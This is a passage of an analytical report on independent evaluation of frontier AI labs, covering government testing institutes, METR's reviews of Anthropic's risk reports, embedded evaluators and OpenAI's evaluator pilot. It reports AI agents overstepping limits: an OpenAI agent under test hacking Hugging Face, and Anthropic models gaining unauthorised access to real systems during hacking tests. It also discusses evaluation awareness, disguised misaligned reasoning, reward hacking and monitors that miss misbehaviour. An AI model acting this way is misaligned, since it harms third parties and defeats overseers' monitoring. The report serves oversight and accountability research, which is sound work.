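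Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models meet the government's standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets that standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The officials who ran Millennium Challenge similarly set the rules and judged the result. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they don't depend on money from AI developers and many of their staff already work with secret material. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government's framework for voluntary testing was still unpublished in September, a month after officials had finalised it.

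CAISI has become less stable. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order in September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an organisation without a permanent leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

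Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials will move there and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross's office made the request to withhold models from Britain. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more attention and money, and they may be right that a tester close to the president is more likely to be heard.

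The government also has influence beyond its voluntary scheme. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A bad test result could therefore lead the administration to restrict a release, even though CAISSI has no power to block one. But because this power is unwritten, companies have no clear standard to meet, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are acting on test results or something else.

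### Independence from companies and from politicians

Public funding frees both institutes from a conflict of interest that affects many private evaluators, who can lose fees if a company dislikes their findings. AISI can still lose access to the company's next model, which gives it a reason to be tactful. The institutes also have national security expertise that few private testers could match, and both companies said this made the 2025 tests more effective.

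The institutes' lack of formal authority mattered little in those tests because the companies also wanted the flaws fixed. OpenAI had no reason to leave a vulnerability in ChatGPT Agent, and fixing it took a day. The lack of authority would matter more if an institute found that a model was too dangerous to release. Delay could cost the company a great deal of money, and the voluntary arrangements do not oblige its leaders to explain why they released the model anyway.

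It would help if the institutes published more about their testing. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers share crash-test data with the public and set national standards. The institutes could publish counts of open weaknesses without the details, as GAO did with the airport vulnerabilities, and say which models they had tested and for how long. Institutes in different countries could then compare results. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the EU, now concentrates on the science of measurement. Its first guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, covers automated tests of ability and leaves red teaming for possible later work.

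Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and help set requirements for the private firms that test AI systems for the British government, especially systems used in critical infrastructure. An official accreditation body could then certify the firms. This would give Britain some leverage as a customer, since AI companies that wanted government contracts would have to submit to testing. Such testing would not replace early access, because a buyer usually examines a product that is already for sale, and many of the weaknesses AISI found in 2025 were in safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet released.

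## METR's reviews of Anthropic, from written reports to work inside the company

Since 2025 Anthropic has asked METR, an American nonprofit, to check the company's written arguments that its AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has mostly agreed that the risk was low but has found serious gaps in the arguments. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company, with access close to that of its own staff.

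### What METR is and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, investigates incidents and reviews companies' safety claims. It began as ARC Evals, a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR has piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

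In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It had earlier won support through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units of text in which they measure use. With this funding, METR could probably survive losing any one company's goodwill, but only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models.

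### Reviewing an argument instead of a model

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR mostly examines an argument, whereas the government institutes attacked safeguards. Anthropic writes a risk report, which sets out ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe and reasons for thinking each unlikely, and METR checks whether the reasons hold. This makes METR's role closer to what the Defense Science Board calls a devil's advocate than to what it calls a surrogate adversary. METR can't prove a weakness by producing a stolen file, as an attacker could, but it can compare Anthropic's public claims with evidence the public never sees.

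The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. It concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". It also argued that this conclusion would apply to some future models.

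Two Anthropic employees reviewed the pilot report internally, and METR reviewed it from outside. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), METR saw drafts of the redacted and unredacted versions, along with other material. Both organisations revised their documents during the review. The reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and the process would not have worked if the company had been trying to game it.

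METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that the reasoning was weak in several places. The main disagreement was over Anthropic's tests for misalignment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so they may have missed other, similar cases. METR recommended investigating more deeply both evaluation awareness and whether the model could disguise misaligned reasoning.

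METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is not available before a release, so a review finished before the launch would have had to rely more on the arguments METR considered weak.

Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March, three weeks after the original. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews and told readers to rely mainly on the first. Publishing both lets readers see how good the company's own analysis was. If a reviewer comments only on the final draft, the company may get credit for finding problems that the reviewer pointed out.

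METR was harsher in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR later updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* but did not change that conclusion.

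### The October 2026 review

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two others are that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without the company knowing, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if a model were misaligned.

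Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR and published their findings on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

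The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this. This is a good reason to let reviewers see unredacted documents, since redactions can make a company look better than the full evidence would.

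Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" because they relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Allowing such a critical review to be published counts in Anthropic's favour. But while a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it has allowed, so one published review is little evidence of whether it would allow a more damaging one.

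### Agreeing with the answer but not the reasons

It matters when a reviewer accepts a conclusion but rejects much of the argument for it, because a low risk can have different causes, and some of them last longer than others.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that a model with such aims could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model is much more capable and the chance that it could carry out such a plan rises to 50%, the overall risk rises 50-fold to 2.5%, even though the other two figures are unchanged. If Anthropic could show that the chance of dangerous aims was only 0.1%, the risk from the more capable model would be 0.025%. These figures are invented, but they show why safety that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to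 be reassessed with every new model.

Anthropic seems to recognise this problem. Its August report lists among its limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

METR formed its own view of the risk and asked separately whether Anthropic's evidence could support the company's view. A reviewer who judges the conclusion separately from the reasoning is probably scrutinizing the case seriously. A captured reviewer would be likely to accept both, while one chosen for pessimism, like the members of Team B's main panel, would be likely to reject both. Anthropic can also learn from METR's review which part of its case is weakest.

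However, this kind of verdict can suit a company, which is free to quote the agreement and leave out the rest. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion on catastrophic risk in March, October and November, so these reviews don't show what either organisation would do if METR found a model too dangerous to use.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published two more documents, this time about AI that helps to build better AI. If AI is safe because its capabilities are limited, how long it stays safe depends on how fast those capabilities grow.

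METR had much better access for this work. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

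Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the METR staff involved also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast.

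The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt the company had expressed in private. A threshold meant to give early warning is of little use if readers cannot tell how close the company may be to it. The figure of 1.97 should not be taken as precise, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes researchers from both organisations as very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

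Few outsiders can form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace could help another do the same. For the same reason, the most useful evidence on this subject will often be the hardest to publish. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they must take on trust.

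### How evaluators came to work inside companies

In an embedded evaluation, outside assessors work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems. Support for this approach grew after July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the attack surprised OpenAI's officials. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow its AI development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

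METR briefly investigated how the agents had behaved. Its president testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, at a hearing on "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, the saved version the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. Models that recognise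 a test are a further problem. METR had similarly argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risk.

Apollo is right that a test that starts after an attack cannot prevent it. It is less clear whether embedded evaluators would have prevented this one. OpenAI's own employees had employee-level access, and the attack still surprised them. Outsiders with the same access might have asked different questions or missed the same signs. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

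In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that each leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the arrangement whatever other companies did.

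Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Amodei's, because a company can work with an auditor without giving it access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive made a pledge similar to Amodei's, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that pledge.

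### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work. Anthropic gave the team's six members company computers and desks. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, writes that they have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR will publish its findings, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

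Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable, but could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators are meant to see this material and report their conclusions. Anthropic's criteria for choosing them include independence and expertise in testing advanced models. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

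A month earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such arrangements should contain. The table compares the letter's demands with the terms of METR's two latest pieces of work.

| | October review | November assessment | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | Anthropic's internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive other data | Whatever senior staff doing similar work can see |
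| Company's power over the text | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction for a limited time and for listed reasons |
| Redactions made | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Does not apply |

Anthropic removed a great deal from the November assessment but nothing from the October review, even though it had more power over the October review. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen more for the November assessment. Evaluators with deeper access see more confidential information, so better access will not automatically produce more informative public reports. The letter's demand for a time limit on redactions therefore seems one of its most valuable. Information that would help a competitor in November may be harmless a year later, and releasing it would let outsiders check whether METR's conclusions had been reasonable.

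### How the arrangement meets the four conditions

Access is the strongest part. METR's staff can now look at documents and systems directly instead of relying on a report written by Anthropic. But six people can read only a small share of what they are allowed to see. In one search of its own records, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination. Six people reading 200 transcripts a day each would need about 21 years to read them all. They will have to sample the transcripts or use AI to search them, and the most convenient AI to use is Anthropic's own. Reviewers also need good methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

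METR has become more independent in one important respect, since Anthropic has given up its veto, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. The open letter calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. METR's funding gives it some of that protection, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic doesn't have to invite METR back.

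METR's authority is the weakest part of the arrangement. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing, and Anthropic's managers will presumably read what METR writes. But Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank supervisor's power comes from the state. Apollo supports embedded evaluation, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The letter would give evaluators prompt and unfiltered communication with a company's board, which would at least take their findings past the managers whose work they had criticised.

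METR's reviews of the risk reports have also come too late to affect the release of the models they covered. METR reported in October and November on models that Anthropic had in July, and the company had released several newer ones by then, though METR separately tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. The reviews can still influence later models and the next report. Working inside the company should shorten the delay, because evaluators can raise a problem while staff are still training a model.

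### The risk of capture

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may adopt their assumptions or soften a finding to protect a working relationship. METR faced this risk before October. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges argues that METR would have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally count as having a conflict of interest. The comparison is fair, and AI evaluation has no equivalent binding rule. Gyges also says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That claim is hard to reconcile with METR's record, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish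 the verdicts of May and October. But METR reached both before its staff began working inside Anthropic, so those verdicts are not evidence of how embedding will affect its judgement.

Capture can also be less personal. When METR reviews a risk report, Anthropic has already chosen the claims, the threats and most of the evidence. METR could assess every claim fairly and still miss a danger that Anthropic had not thought to include, much as the submarine security programme missed a spy. METR's own assessments partly remedy this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could put its own questions to all four companies.

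METR also states at the top of its reports what the company could redact and whether this affected the conclusions. It discloses its ties, and it has kept its review of an original draft public after the company revised the text. These practices help readers detect capture but do not prevent it. Several evaluators would help more, particularly if they published their disagreements, as the open letter recommends. If METR's reviews became steadily milder than those of an evaluator with no office at Anthropic, readers would have reason to worry.

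Embedding also gives confidential information to an organisation that may be easier to break into. METR disclosed in August that intruders had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment should reduce this risk, but it also lets Anthropic see more of what they do.

### What Anthropic has changed

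Anthropic has revised at least two risk reports during METR's reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) also reported that one of its staff had found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and that some of them had since been patched.

Anthropic found a serious incident while preparing records for METR, before METR had examined anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case. The company then searched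 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth case without having to prepare its records for an outsider.

It is harder to tell whether METR's criticism has changed larger decisions. METR questioned Anthropic's tests in March, and Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August, but by then it also had more capable models and might have raised the rating anyway. METR's advice to investigate evaluation awareness more deeply seems to have had only a partial effect. In August Anthropic still listed as a limitation of its report that awareness might be more common than it believed, and in November cheema made a similar complaint about the assessment of Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic published METR's recommendations with its response to each, outsiders could see which it had accepted, which it had rejected and why.

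## OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. Two months later OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The evaluators will see much more than outsiders normally do, but OpenAI controls what they see and can have some of it removed from their reports. At least two of them have the right to tell the public about limits OpenAI placed on their work, which may be the most useful term in the agreements.

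### From the promise to the pilot

On 12 September, Altman responded to Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators by calling employee-like access "a great idea", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers. Mowshowitz understood Altman to be pledging that OpenAI would do the same, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls his statement a vow, though the quoted words alone could be just praise for Anthropic's plan.

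Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for how they should work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, provided the delay has a limit. If the company could extend the delay indefinitely, it would control when bad news came out.

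At the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman had endorsed. OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets them, but he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and suspects the company is retreating from it. He is still glad that credible outsiders are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow.

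In the announcement, OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Under these terms, an assessor starts with the material that the two sides agreed was relevant and has to ask for more, whereas an employee who notices something odd can usually look around for an explanation.

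### What the four organisations will examine

| Evaluator | Question | Main materials | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Six people for four months |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run might its tests and monitors have missed? | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour, monitoring records | One training run, with a separate test of monitors planned |
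| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | Model internals | Continuing collaboration |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results, and reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task as intended.

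Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo will publish one report on what training encourages, and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. The pilot builds on earlier joint work with OpenAI, which showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over users' instructions or over what OpenAI's leaders say they want. Apollo therefore has experience of where such problems arise, and has been willing to publish unflattering results about OpenAI.

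METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The largest run is a sensible choice because METR would probably learn less from a small one. METR also recently helped OpenAI test its monitors, the systems that check models for misbehaviour, and the two have a preliminary agreement to do so again.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests as well as its models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that it wants to know how well those tests capture the behaviour they are meant to measure. This may be a good use of six weeks, because a flaw in a test that OpenAI reuses could affect its judgement of many models, including ones Transluce never sees.

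Goodfire has a different assignment, which is to analyse models' internals with its own software. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that OpenAI recently wanted to buy is an awkward choice as a public watchdog. Its work could still make models safer, since its findings go to the people who can act on them.

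Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce therefore can't lose a fee over an unfavourable report. It might still lose further access, because the two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

### Three dismissals in October

Six weeks before it announced the pilot, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said it had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI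 Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

Korbak identified METR by name. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and he was its technical contact during the investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details.

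In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni was working on commitments by several companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. They say that board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Koch reports that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, Wang's case involved no outsider. She had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

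OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. On 9 October it said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Much of the dispute depends on how clear OpenAI's policies were. The researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. OpenAI could answer this by publishing the rules in force in September, without revealing the information at issue. Until it does, outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right. Koch complains that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. The promise and the reported firings are compatible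 if the researchers bypassed an agreed procedure, because a company that gives outsiders access has more need of confidentiality rules. Koch's complaint is much stronger if there was no settled procedure.

The dismissals could make other employees less candid, whichever side is right. Employees now risk their careers if they answer an evaluator's question too fully, but probably risk nothing if they answer too narrowly. The letter says that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though its writers have an obvious interest in saying so and nobody has measured the effect. Dissent seems to have been fairly open before the dismissals, since according to the letter 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development.

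Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also worried that it would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR. Outsiders can't tell whether it reduced the evaluators' access because of the dismissals, since they don't know what terms it would have offered otherwise.

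### Rules for talking to employees

Under the pilot's rules, Apollo may speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

These rules are clearer than the ones the dismissed researchers describe, and they protect employees who stay within them. But employees cannot report a problem privately if the evaluators have to tell the company first. In Israel before October 2023, some of the best evidence about Hamas's plans came from a sergeant and from soldiers watching the border, and a list of approved contacts might well have left them out.

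Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These would show what employees say to one another when they are not preparing an answer for an outsider.

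OpenAI would have legitimate reasons for withholding its Slack messages, which presumably contain personal and commercial information unrelated to safety. As a compromise, OpenAI could let evaluators search the channels used by its safety and training teams. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for assessing its safety claims. That may be true of the models, but it doesn't answer Von Arx's point, because evaluators also need to learn about problems that the official claims leave out.

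Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says this gives assessors a way to use what they learn informally. The rule protects readers against rumours and misunderstandings, but OpenAI could use it to keep a true but embarrassing statement out of a report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

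### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", a category that could include most of what an embedded evaluator learns. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo's terms usefully rule out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable. In practice it may be hard to tell which motive is behind a request, because a damaging finding about a secret training method is both unfavourable and confidential.

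The other exception concerns models that OpenAI uses internally and has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one of these but cannot publish results about it. This removes much of the public benefit of embedding, because if Transluce found one of the internal-use risks that Apollo Research warns about, it could not tell the public. OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but that reason mostly disappears once the model is on sale. It is unclear from Transluce's published terms whether the restriction ends then.

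OpenAI's record makes this restriction harder to accept. Koch writes that after the Hugging Face incident, the company kept quiet for weeks about at least one other incident involving its AI agents, until outside investigators found it. Altman later conceded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked.

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. Transluce first takes disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

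This gives Transluce some of the authority that many red teams in earlier cases lacked. The Air Force's cyber testers could report to the organisation they had tested, and Van Riper could complain only to the general whose command owned the concepts being tested. Transluce can bypass the managers whose evaluations it criticises, much as Israel's devil's advocate could write to the most senior people in the country. But Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to reply or OpenAI to change anything.

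OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Conflicts can arise because people move between these organisations. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. However, a company could use its approval power to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

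### Saying publicly what was refused

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has said it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot.

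Evaluators have seen the evidence that OpenAI redacts from their reports, but not the evidence it refuses to let them access. Readers see neither, and if a report is heavily redacted, they may be unable to tell whether OpenAI redacted the missing evidence or refused access to it, unless the evaluators say.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, evaluators who received everything they asked for would find it 90% of the time, and those refused an important set of records would find it 20% of the time. Neither group raises false alarms. The evaluators report that they found no serious flaw, but OpenAI has redacted the supporting evidence.

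If the report gives no information about refusals, the reader might think it equally likely that the evaluators got the records or didn't. A serious flaw would then escape them 45% of the time, the average of 10% and 80%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw after the favourable report is

0.3 × 0.45 / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7), or about 16%.

If the report states that OpenAI refused nothing important, the chance falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. If it states that OpenAI refused the records, the chance is 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%, so the report gives little reassurance. The redacted evidence is the same in all three cases, so a single sentence about access should move the reader's estimate from 16% to either 4% or 26%.

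A refusal can also be evidence in itself. Suppose the company would refuse the records 80% of the time if there were a flaw, because someone there suspected what they might show, and 20% of the time if there were none. The chance of a flaw after a favourable report with a declared refusal is then

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 58%.

The reader began at 30%, so the favourable report has made matters look worse. This may be unfair to a company that refused for ordinary commercial reasons, so it helps if evaluators also publish the company's reasons. Listing refusals also gives companies an incentive to refuse less often, especially if evaluators always do it, since readers can then treat an empty list as good news. If evaluators are allowed to list refusals but don't have to, a report without any might mean that the company refused nothing or that the evaluators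 chose to be polite.

Even when evaluators use disclosure fully, they can list only the requests they thought to make, and they will not ask for records they have never heard of. Talking with employees is one of the main ways to learn that such records exist, so narrow rules about whom evaluators may talk to also weaken their account of what they missed.

### The pilot measured against Apollo's principles

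At the end of September, Apollo Research published principles for embedded evaluations, which it calls a minimal starting point. It wants evaluators to have influence on decisions and enough access and resources. It also proposes that they try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer and report the results publicly.

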